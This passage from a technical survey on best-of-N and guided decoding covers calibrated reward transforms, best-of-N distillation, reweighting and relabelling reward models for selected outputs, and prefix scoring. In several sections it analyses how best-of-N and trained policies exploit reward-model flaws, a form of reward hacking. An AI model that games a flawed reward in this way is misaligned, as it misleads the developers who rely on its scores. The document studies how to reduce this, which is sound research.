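with $f$ again proportional to $e^{\Phi/\beta}$. Here negative exponents work well: $-e^{-5u}$ for worst-of-2 and $-e^{-10u}$ for worst-of-4. The second function gives rewards of about −0.90, −0.37 and −0.007 at ranks of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50. Training therefore concentrates on removing the most dangerous responses, and making a fairly safe answer safer earns almost nothing.

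### Errors in the estimated ranks

A steep function magnifies errors in $\hat{u}$. For one prompt, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated ranks of all responses satisfy

$$|\hat{u} - u| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

With $K = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.136. The reward is off by at most that amount under the identity function, but under $e^{10u}$ it can be off by a factor of $e^{1.36} \approx 3.9$ in either direction. Reducing the factor to 1.5 would take about 1,100 reference samples per prompt. The errors don't average out during training because the method draws the reference samples once and reuses them.

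This bound is pessimistic near the top because it has to hold at every rank. The standard error of $\hat{u}$ for a single response is $\sqrt{u(1-u)/K}$. This is 0.03 at $u = 0.9$, which changes $e^{10u}$ by a factor of 1.35, and 0.01 at $u = 0.99$, which changes it by a factor of 1.1.

A more serious problem at the top of the scale is that every response that beats all 100 reference samples gets $\hat{u} = 1$, so training can't favour the better ones. A response at the true 99th percentile beats them all 37% of the time, and one at the 99.9th percentile does so 90% of the time. Once the policy regularly beats all 100 samples, the reward hardly guides it any further. The problem grows with $N$, because a larger $N$ makes the highest ranks more important.

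Far fewer samples can be enough when the function is less steep. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained on the rank itself, using 1 to 20 reference samples per prompt. Their method replaces PPO with a regression on stored responses, which is possible because uniform ranks give the normalizing constant of the optimal policy exactly, as $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. When a stronger model had written the stored responses, one to three reference samples captured most of the benefit, since nearly all of those responses ranked high. When the reference policy had written them, more samples kept improving the result. These experiments judged single responses, so they don't show how many samples $e^{10u}$ and best-of-N would need.

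The calibration also takes computation. Balashankar and colleagues used $K = 100$ and estimate that drawing and scoring the samples took about 29% of the total training compute. They counted a training step as three times the work of a forward pass, over the equivalent of 80 epochs.

### Results with PaLM-2

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method using Google's PaLM-2 S as both the policy and the reward model. They used two Anthropic datasets of human preferences, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and a set of Reddit post summaries. The evaluator, the larger PaLM-2 M, agreed with the human preference labels 76% to 78% of the time. Human raters on these tasks often agree with one another less than 77% of the time.

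Before training any policies, they drew 100 reference responses to each of 10 random prompts from the helpfulness test set and plotted each response's reward score against its rank. On most of the prompts, the points lay far from the diagonal, and the shape varied from prompt to prompt. They call such a reward model miscalibrated, meaning that the same difference in score can correspond to different differences in rank, so training on raw scores puts more pressure on some prompts than on others. The term doesn't imply that the model ordered the responses wrongly, which the plot can't show because it contains no reference labels.

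The comparison methods were PPO on raw scores, two methods that imitate best-of-N, and IPO, which also optimizes the ordinary win rate. With four samples per prompt and the transformation $e^{10u}$, the new method's largest reported gains in best-of-N win rate over the best of these methods were 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization. With a negative exponent, the largest reported gain in worst-of-N win rate on harmlessness was 5%.

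Other results support the theory's explanation of the gains. As the toy model predicts, $e^{5u}$ did better for best-of-2 on helpfulness and $e^{10u}$ did better for best-of-4. Both functions beat the older methods at $N = 2$, 4 and 32, so a developer who is unsure of the final $N$ doesn't need to match the function to it exactly. On helpfulness and summarization, the advantage was larger at $N = 32$ than at $N = 4$. The exponential functions also helped with a procedure that samples up to 32 times, stopping when a response exceeds the reference policy's 85th percentile.

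Ranking the scores helped even without best-of-N selection. Training on $u$ itself gave a better trade-off between ordinary win rate and KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best existing methods on summarization. It performed about as well as one restricted version of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt.

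Balashankar and colleagues inserted a fixed phrase at the start of every preferred response in the training data, such as "Sure" in the helpfulness set, and then tested reward models on pairs with the phrase in the worse response. Calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones. Ranking alone doesn't explain this, because exact ranking never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt and so can't correct a wrong preference. The benefit may have come from training separate calibrated reward models, as they did. A developer who only converts existing scores to ranks shouldn't expect the same protection.

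### When the reward is wrong at the top

The theory uses the same reward $r$ to select the best response and to decide whether that response beats the reference policy's, which makes $r$ correct by definition. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* also takes win rate as its objective, on the grounds that developers train and test reward models on pairwise comparisons, but it still finds that best-of-N can exploit the reward model's errors.

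Transforming the reward can make that exploitation worse. For the same three toy policies, suppose that the top 0.1% of reference responses by score have a flaw that fools the reward model. Best-of-4 then returns a flawed response 0.4% of the time with the reference policy, about 2.7% after training with the identity function, and about 7.5% after training with $e^{10u}$, even though the two trained policies are equally far from the reference policy. If a reward model already shows over-optimization, that should be addressed before training a policy on a steep function of its scores.

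A larger model judged the results of the PaLM-2 experiments, which is partly reassuring. But it was trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model, so the two may share mistakes, and no human raters checked the selected responses. A developer can check quality against reference labels without first running best-of-N at every setting. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) weights logged ordinary responses by their score ranks to estimate the quality of best-of-N outputs. The estimate stays statistically valid even when its model of the reward is wrong.

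Tree search guided by prefix scores generally falls outside the class of calibrated procedures. Suppose two complete solutions each outrank 95% of the reference policy's solutions, but one starts with a conventional step and the other with an odd step that the process reward model scores poorly. Beam search may keep the first and drop the second before it is complete. Their chances of selection then differ although their final ranks are equal, so no function $g$ of the final rank can describe the procedure. Lemma 1 still guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but we can't use the toy model to find it, and no function of the final rank, including $e^{10u}$, is guaranteed to be suitable.

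### Imitating best-of-N

Several methods resemble InfAlign but have a different goal. Best-of-N distillation, for example, trains a policy whose single samples resemble the winners of best-of-N, so that the system generates one sample instead of $N$. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this with training a policy for a deployed system that still uses best-of-N.

Distillation targets the distribution $N \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, u^{N-1}$. Ordinary KL-regularized training reaches the same distribution with the reward $\log u$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, because $e^{(N-1)\log u} = u^{N-1}$. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the KL divergence from the trained policy to the best-of-N distribution. *BOND* (2024) minimizes a divergence that combines both directions of KL, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness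 of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) trains on the best and worst responses in each batch. According to *Faster WIND* (2024), BOND can also update its reference policy gradually during training, so the policy imitates an improving target.

Distillation is an excellent choice if the system will use only single samples. Best-of-N comes close to the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence, and the BoNBoN policy achieved high win rates with little change to other aspects of its responses. Amini and colleagues found that best-of-N itself performed best on text-generation and summarization tasks, and that their distilled policy came closest to it.

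Using best-of-N on top of a distilled policy is less efficient. Applying best-of-4 to a policy that perfectly imitates best-of-4 gives the same distribution as best-of-16 from the reference policy. The combination beats the reference policy's best-of-4 only 80% of the time, the same rate as for single samples. It also inherits the reward model's weaknesses at $N = 16$, which a developer who thinks of the system as best-of-4 could miss.

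Matrenok and colleagues prove that a broad class of increasing functions leads to the same optimal policy when $\beta$ is small enough. This is compatible with the claim that the function matters. With a very small $\beta$, the policy produces only top-ranked responses, and any smooth function is close to a straight line over a narrow enough range. But $e^{10u}$ is nearly straight only within the top few percent of ranks, so at a moderate distance from the reference policy, such as the 0.92 nats above, the functions give clearly different policies. Matrenok and colleagues add that the functions can also give different results in practice because training seldom reaches the optimum. In their preliminary tests, $\log u$ did slightly worse than $u$.

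### Training on the selected response

Developers can also train for best-of-N without a reference distribution. Suppose a checker always recognizes a correct answer, and let $p$ be the policy's failure rate on a problem. Best-of-N then succeeds with probability $1 - p^N$. Training for this success rate multiplies the ordinary training signal on each problem by $N p^{N-1}$, as differentiation shows. At $N = 4$, the factor is 2.9 when the policy fails 90% of the time, 0.5 when it fails half the time, and 0.004 when it fails 10% of the time. Problems that the policy usually solves contribute little to training, because four attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer.

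*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) derives training algorithms from this idea. The exponential function has a similar effect when answers are scored only as right or wrong. On a problem where 20% of reference samples are correct, a correct answer has $u = 0.9$ and a wrong one has $u = 0.4$. On a problem where 80% are correct, the values are 0.6 and 0.1. The difference is 0.5 on both problems if the reward is $u$ itself, but under $e^{10u}$ it is 20 times larger on the harder problem.

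For graded rewards, Bagirov and colleagues train on the expected maximum of $k$ samples, which they estimate by counting subsets, as when estimating a best-of-N curve from one pool. They draw a batch of $n$ responses and reward each one with the sum of the maxima of all $k$-member subsets that contain it, divided by the total number of $k$-member subsets. For example, with $k = 2$, four responses with rewards 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 get transformed rewards of about 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50. The third response was above the batch average of 0.425 before the transformation but is below the new average of 0.35, so training for best-of-2 makes it slightly less likely, whereas ordinary training would make it more likely.

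Because the comparison group comes from the current policy, the ranks don't bunch at the top as the policy improves. However, this method needs several samples per prompt throughout training, whereas InfAlign-CTRL draws its comparison samples once. Bagirov and colleagues report that it raises the expected maximum on coding tasks by up to 3.7 percentage points over other methods. They credit the basic estimator to earlier work and extend it to training on samples from a slightly older version of the policy, which is how large training systems usually operate.

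In their general formulation, Chow and colleagues use a learned verifier to select one of the $N$ responses and a separate reward, such as whether that response's final answer is correct, to train the policy. If a certain kind of wrong answer easily fools the verifier, the policy can learn to stop writing it. They also adapt training on expert answers so that it makes those answers more probable as outputs of best-of-N instead of as single samples.

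Chow and colleagues ran their main experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Training with the learned verifier in the loop raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%, but coverage improved little. When training used the true reward as the selector instead, coverage with 32 attempts rose from 60.0% to 67.0%, but best-of-32 accuracy with the learned verifier improved much less. They conclude that training has to use the same verifier as the deployed system. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the best of their methods raised coverage with 16 attempts from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

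Balashankar and colleagues object that this approach mainly suits right-or-wrong rewards and has no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal policy may put all its probability on a few high-reward responses and lose abilities that other tasks need. The objection matters most for a general chatbot. For a model that only solves mathematics problems, losing its conversational style may be acceptable. Chow and colleagues' policy also improved on two mathematics benchmarks that they kept out of training, which suggests that it had not merely memorized answers.

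On MATH, before training, 60.0% of problems had a correct answer among the 32 samples, but the verifier selected a correct one on just 26.8%. The system therefore returned a wrong answer on about a third of all problems even though it had sampled a correct one. Training the policy around the verifier recovered only 4 percentage points. Recovering much more would require a verifier that ranks the candidates better.

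## Refitting the reward model on the outputs best-of-N selects

The obvious way to make a reward model rank candidates better is to train it on data that resemble what best-of-N returns. A developer can give more weight to the existing labelled examples that most resemble selected outputs, or pay to have the selected outputs labelled. Some methods also adapt a reward model using unlabelled text.

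### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Covariate shift means that a model's inputs change between training and use while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Best-of-N causes this kind of shift. A wrong solution is wrong whether it was a random sample or the winner among 64, but winners are a different mix of texts. (The assumption fails for step scores that forecast success, because a new policy changes the correct forecast. Raters may also make more mistakes on selected outputs.)

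Importance weighting corrects the mix. Let $\ell(y)$ be the reward model's loss on an example $y$, and let $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{new}}$ be the probabilities that the old and new samplers produce it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{new}}}[\ell(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{old}}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\mathrm{new}}(y)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}\,\ell(y)\right].$$

An example that the new sampler produces three times as often as the old one counts three times in the fit.

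Weighting helps most when the reward model is too simple to fit all the data well. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that, and nine in ten ordinary answers are shorter than 300 words. A reward model that can only fit a straight line to length will fit one that slopes upward, because most of the data are short answers. This slope is wrong for a policy that usually writes 400 words, and weighting the long answers more heavily would reverse it. A more flexible reward model with enough data would learn both the rise and the fall, so weighting would mostly add variance by making the fit depend on fewer examples. Large reward models are flexible but have limited data, so experiments are needed to determine how much weighting helps them.

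### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) report the most direct test in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They built their method for policies changed by reinforcement learning and did not apply it to best-of-N.

Ackermann and colleagues start their analysis with a reward model fitted on pairs of responses from the starting policy $\pi^1$. With unlimited data, the fit converges to the best approximation of the raters' preferences on $\pi^1$'s responses. Once training has changed the policy to $\pi^i$, the next update needs the best approximation on $\pi^i$'s responses. These two approximations generally differ if the reward model can't represent the raters' preferences exactly, and more labels on $\pi^1$'s responses won't remove the difference. Ackermann and colleagues interpret over-optimization as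 a result of this kind of shift.

The correction weights each labelled pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The raters' choice cancels out of the ratio because they would judge the same pair in the same way under either policy. The formula requires no new samples or labels, but the developer has to know the probability that the original policy gave each response. Refitting after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

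1. Sample pairs from the starting policy, label them and fit the reward model.
2. Train the policy on its scores for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute the weights for the stored pairs and refit the reward model.
4. Continue training with the new reward model, now penalizing KL divergence from the policy at the end of the previous stage.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The KL reference is moved at each stage because the refitted reward model should be most accurate near the current policy. The value network, which PPO uses to predict rewards, is also reset at each stage. Refitting more often than every 100,000 samples gave worse results, possibly because a newly reset value network is inaccurate.

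The weights can vary enormously. If the new policy doubles the probability of each of 50 tokens, the ratio for that response is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, if no weight exceeds $W$, the excess loss of the weighted fit is at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise. The bound shrinks as $n$ grows, but it is proportional to $W$. Other work on off-policy estimation reports the same difficulty. The thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the variance of importance-weighted estimates can be unbounded, and in a simulation in *OTROPE* (2026), estimators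 based on probability ratios performed poorly when the two distributions overlapped little.

To stabilize the weights, Ackermann and colleagues replace $w$ with

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)w}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9,\; \eta = 0.001.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, and the exponent brings every weight close to 1. The largest possible weight is $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$, and a pair that the new policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to produce still gets a weight of 0.90. The paper describes the exponent as roughly a geometric mean over tokens, but a geometric mean over its 106-token responses would need an exponent about nine times larger.

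They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on a chatbot dataset with short answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters and labelled about 278,000 pairs. It also judged how often each trained policy beat the dataset's reference answers:

| Win rate (%) | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chatbot, Pythia 1B | Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B |
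|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| WPO | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| RLP-SPG | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| Corrected, two stages | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| Corrected, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

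DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and WPO is a weighted version of it. RLP-SPG refits the reward model on new responses with automatically generated labels. The first column averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-stage method, while the other columns come from single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgements, the three-stage method reached 70.4%, against 57.0% for PPO. The extra work raised the running time from 549 to 653 minutes.

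It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weights. In a single-seed ablation on the summarization task, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The new KL reference accounts for about two thirds of the three-stage improvement, and refitting accounts for the rest. But no run in the ablation refitted the reward model with equal weights, and weights this close to 1 are hard to distinguish from equal ones. In another test, raising $\eta$ to 0.03 made the weights much more unequal, but the win rate was 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for the standard setting. The clearest evidence for weighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the corrected policy came close to the optimum while ordinary PPO stagnated. The reward model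 in that problem had only four hidden units, and the weights were unflattened.

### Weights for best-of-N

Best-of-N has a much simpler weight. The formula below is a derivation from the density given earlier, not a result from Ackermann and colleagues. Without ties, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response with calibrated reward $u$ by $N u^{N-1}$, so this is also the importance weight of a labelled reference sample:

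$$w(u) = N u^{N-1}.$$

It never exceeds $N$, and it depends only on the response's rank, so nobody needs to know token probabilities.

The cost is a smaller effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. For $n$ labels with weights $w_i$, it is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, or approximately $n\,\mathbb{E}[w]^2/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. Since $u$ is uniform for reference samples, $\mathbb{E}[w] = 1$ and

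$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \int_0^1 N^2 u^{2N-2}\,du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1}, \qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}} = n\,\frac{2N-1}{N^2}.$$

| | $N=4$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective size of 1,000 labelled responses | 438 | 121 | 31 |
| Effective size of 1,000 labelled pairs | 191 | 15 | 1 |
| Ordinary labels needed to match 1,000 labelled winners | 2,286 | 8,258 | 32,252 |

The row for pairs assumes that both responses must resemble best-of-N outputs, as in the formula for $\pi^i$, so the two weights multiply and the loss of precision is squared.

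Flattening the weight $N u^{N-1}$ by raising it to the power $\eta$ makes it proportional to $u^{\eta(N-1)}$, and so to the weight for a smaller batch of size $N' = 1 + \eta(N-1)$. With $N = 64$ and $\eta = 0.1$, $N'$ is 7.3, and 1,000 labels have an effective size of 255. The fit is steadier, but it is weighted for the outputs of best-of-7 instead of best-of-64.

The ranks also need to be accurate. At $N = 64$, a response ranked at 0.99 gets nearly twice the weight of one at 0.98, and errors of that size are common with 100 reference samples. It helps to compute each response's rank with a reward model that was not trained on that response's label. Otherwise the model may have memorized that a flawed response is bad, in which case it will rank the response low and give it almost no weight.

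A deeper difficulty is that $u$ comes from the reward model being refitted. The refitted model ranks responses differently, so best-of-N selects different winners and the old weights no longer apply. The developer has to recompute the ranks, refit and repeat, checking each time whether the selected outputs have improved.

These rounds of refitting may not converge. In the length example, the first reward model's scores rise with length, so best-of-64 returns very long answers. Refitting with more weight on those answers makes scores fall with length, and best-of-64 then returns the shortest answers in the batch. Giving those more weight makes scores rise with length again. Reinforcement learning is less prone to this because the KL penalty keeps each new policy near the responses for which the reward model was refitted. Best-of-N draws a fresh batch from the whole reference distribution every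 time, so the reward model has to rank the current winners correctly without giving high scores to bad answers it used to score low. Averaging the weights from several rounds may reduce the swings, but a model that can only fit a straight line cannot score both very short and very long answers correctly.

Weighting also can't reveal a flaw that no labelled example contains. The top-scoring flaw in the earlier example occurs in one ordinary response in 1,000 but in 6% of best-of-64 winners. There is a 37% chance that a random sample of 1,000 labelled responses doesn't include it.

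### Labelling what the search returns

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observed that agents learn to exploit a frozen reward model. They recommended gathering feedback while the agent trains, so that users can correct loopholes as the agent finds them. For best-of-N, this means running the selection procedure on training prompts, labelling the outputs it selects, adding those labels to the old ones and refitting the reward model. The next round does the same with the outputs the new model selects.

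The developer should label the runners-up as well as the winners. Suppose the two highest-scoring answers to a question are a wrong one with a score of 3.1 and a correct one with 2.9. A label on the winner alone shows that its score is too high, but the reward model can fit that label by lowering its scores for every answer to the question by the same amount, which leaves the selection unchanged. Labeling both answers trains the model to score the correct one higher. The pair is also informative because its Bradley-Terry loss is 0.80, compared with only 0.13 for a correctly ordered pair two points apart. Labeling a few randomly chosen answers also helps keep the refitted model from giving high scores to answers that never used to win.

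Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did an early, large-scale version of this refitting. To train a process reward model for competition mathematics, they hired people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. Most of the solutions they showed the labellers were "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. The model had almost certainly scored at least one step wrongly in each of these. In the main phase they collected labels in ten rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The best reward model selected a correct solution on 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, and its lead over the alternatives widened as $N$ grew.

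Human labels were too expensive for a controlled comparison, so Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model to label data for smaller ones. A selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The training set consisted of 80% the highest-scoring wrong solutions and 20% the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. This method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions, measured by best-of-500 accuracy. With 200 solutions per problem, accuracy fell slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues suspected that the training set lacked variety because it included a fifth of the pool.

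They also tried retraining the reward model during this experiment, but the process was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting models were no better. The ten rounds of human labelling therefore don't show that retraining between rounds helped.

Labels on selected outputs can be badly unbalanced. In the main phase of PRM800K, only 13% of solutions ended in a correct answer. A model that predicts whether a whole solution is correct could score 87% by calling every solution wrong, and Lightman and colleagues considered training such a model on these solutions alone problematic. The step labels were more balanced, with 74% of steps correct. Adding random solutions would restore some balance, but in their experiments a model trained on the mixture judged whole solutions no better than one trained on random solutions alone.

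More recently, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selected solutions by uncertainty. Its process reward model has several output heads, each of which predicts whether a step is correct. A stronger language model labels a solution only if, at some step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average confidence is below 95% or their predictions have a standard deviation above 0.005. With 100,000 solutions available, this method matched training on all the labels while using half the labelling budget. At that budget, it beat random selection by 3.3 points on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. Duan and colleagues then filtered over a million solutions, kept about 60% of them, and reached 75.0% on the same test.

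ProcessBench doesn't measure best-of-N accuracy, though, and selecting by uncertainty may miss the errors that hurt best-of-N most. If every head gives a flawed step a 99% chance of being correct, the method won't select that step for labeling. The heads can easily make the same mistake because they share most of their network. Choosing high-scoring solutions with wrong final answers for labeling catches such cases but requires a way to check the answers.

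In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of handling old labels over four rounds of labelling, refitting and reinforcement learning. In each round, the latest policy wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. Pooling the labels from all rounds gave much better policies than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size mixture. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. As in Ackermann and colleagues' work, the outputs changed because of policy training, so the number of useful rounds may differ for best-of-N.

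The ordinary labels add little direct information about the winners. By a derivation like the earlier one, 500 ordinary labels and 500 labels on best-of-64 winners, properly weighted, together give about as much information about winners as 530 labels on winners alone. The ordinary labels are useful mainly because they cover answers that could become winners after the refit.

### Adapting without new labels

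Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use unlabelled text from the new distribution. Their method, DIAL, trains a reward model on labelled source data while a second output, the critic, estimates the distance between source and target texts in the model's internal representations. DIAL also trains the language model to make this distance small. They show that if the reward function changes at most $K$ times as fast as its input, the error on the target data is at most the error on the source data plus $\tfrac{K}{2}$ times the distance between the two distributions.

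DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring English preferences to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when moving from cleaned-up text to noisy internet posts. In a test closer to the present problem, Wu and Choudhury adapted the reward model to the current policy's responses after each epoch of PPO, and the policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts about when to refuse a request. They warn that the method can align the wrong features and that its adversarial training can be unstable.

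DIAL looks less suitable for best-of-N because it computes the reward from the same representations that it tries to make indistinguishable. If it fully succeeded with winners as the target and ordinary samples as the source, the two groups would get the same distribution of scores, and the reward model could no longer recognize good answers. The preference loss on labelled data counteracts this, but the two goals conflict directly, which they don't when the shift is in language or writing style.

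### Choosing a method

At $N = 4$, weighting is worth trying before collecting new labels, because it requires one more fit per round and the existing labels keep over 40% of their effective size. A useful comparison is an unweighted refit, the control missing from Ackermann and colleagues' ablation. At $N = 64$, a label on a winner is as informative about the winners as 32 ordinary labels, so new labels are usually the better choice unless the old set is huge. They are also the only reliable choice when the winners contain a flaw that the old labels miss. If new labels are unavailable and the shift comes mainly from a new language or style, adaptation is reasonable.

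All three methods need some labelled winners for testing. These should be outputs that the refitted model selects on held-out prompts, at the $N$ the system will use, because the old model's winners can't show which outputs the new model has started to overrate.

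## Scoring unfinished text during guided decoding

Tree search and other guided decoding methods need scores for prefixes, and developers often get them from a reward model trained on complete responses. The model outputs a number for any text, but its training may not have determined what that number should be for a prefix.

Guidance can work one token at a time. At each position, the system takes the most likely next tokens (ten, in several of the experiments below), scores the prefix extended by each token $v$, and samples from

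$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\, e^{r(x,\, y_{1:t-1} v)/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as the exact solution of KL-regularized training, with a prefix in place of the finished response. ARGS, an early method of this kind, uses a full-response reward model for $r$ and picks the token with the largest product instead of sampling.

### Why a prefix score can be arbitrary

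Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on whole responses may give a prefix any score. They write the score of a response as the sum of its token rewards. Training constrains only the totals for whole responses, so there are more unknowns than equations.

Two tokens are enough to show this. Suppose a prompt asks for a positive two-word review, each word is one token, and only four responses are possible:

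| Response | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Very good | 3 |
| Not bad | 1 |
| Not good | −1 |
| Very bad | −3 |

The four totals are sums of six token rewards, one for each first word and one for each second word given the first. A developer could set the score of the prefix "Very" to −5, then give "good" a reward of 8 and "bad" a reward of 2, and the totals would still be 3 and −3. Likewise, "Not" could score 5, with −4 for "bad" and −6 for "good".

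With these prefix scores and $\beta = 1$, guidance multiplies the odds of starting with "Not" by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the system almost never writes the best review. If both prefixes scored 0 instead, guidance would leave the first word's probabilities unchanged. The two reward models have the same training loss and pick the same best-of-N winners, so no test on finished responses can distinguish them.

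The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network may do much better. It uses the same weights for prefixes and whole responses, so it will probably give a rude opening a low score even if its training data included no such openings on their own. How much this helps has to be measured.

There is little direct evidence on how well full-response reward models score unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries, left a quarter of the pairs whole, and cut the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, a full-response reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the pairs at those three lengths, respectively, and on 80% of the whole pairs. Each length had only about ten pairs, but the results for the cut pairs together suggest performance near chance.

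Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *From Outcomes to Processes*, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained on full responses gave the higher score to the prefix of the response that turned out better in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50. Perfect accuracy was impossible because the first five tokens often don't reveal which response will turn out better.

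### The score a prefix should have

A useful prefix score forecasts the quality of the finished response. Let $\pi$ be the policy that will write the rest. The target is the expected final reward over its continuations $z$:

$$V^{\pi}(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{1:t})}\big[r(x,\, y_{1:t}\, z)\big].$$

Process reward models trained on completed solutions estimate this quantity when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

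The value of unfinished text is defined relative to the policy that completes it. Suppose the deployed policy follows "Very" with "good" 40% of the time and follows "Not" with "bad" 70% of the time. Then "Very" has a value of $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 3 = -0.6$ and "Not" has a value of 0.4, so "Not" is the better start, even though the best review begins with "Very". If the policy instead followed "Very" with "good" 90% of the time, "Very" would have a value of 2.4 and be the better start. The target also inherits every error in $r$, so even a perfect forecast of it would steer the system towards text that $r$ overrates.

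### Giving every prefix the full response's label

Rashid and colleagues' fix is to change the training data and keep the Bradley-Terry loss. They cut both responses in a labelled pair after the same number of tokens, label the preferred response's prefix as preferred, and train on the shortened pair. Training on every possible cut would take a lot of compute, so they sample some at random. On Reddit summaries, using one and a half times as many shortened pairs as original pairs gave nearly the full benefit.

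With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores of two prefixes $p$ and $q$ then satisfy

$$\sigma\big(r(x,p) - r(x,q)\big) = P(\text{a response starting with } p \text{ beats one starting with } q),$$

where the probability refers to the responses in the preference dataset. (The equation also requires these probabilities to fit the Bradley-Terry form, which flexibility alone doesn't guarantee.) The scores are no longer arbitrary, but they depend on how the dataset's authors happened to finish each prefix.

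This causes trouble when good and bad responses share a prefix. Suppose the dataset contains three comparisons, in which "Very good" beats "Not bad" once and "Not bad" beats "Very bad" twice. The prefix "Very" belongs to the winner in only one of the three comparisons, so the fitted model scores it $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ below "Not". The best response, "Very good", therefore has the lower-scoring prefix. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) use an equivalent set of three comparisons to prove that their earlier method can fail in this way.

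More labels of the same kind won't remove the error, because the reward model already fits the dataset's continuations accurately, and those differ from the deployed policy's. If the policy nearly always follows "Very" with "good", the dataset's one-in-three record is irrelevant to it. When both responses in a pair share the whole prefix, they get the same score, so the pair has no effect on training.

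### Averaging over continuations or taking the best one

Controlled decoding aims at $V^{\pi}$ directly, with the reference policy as $\pi$:

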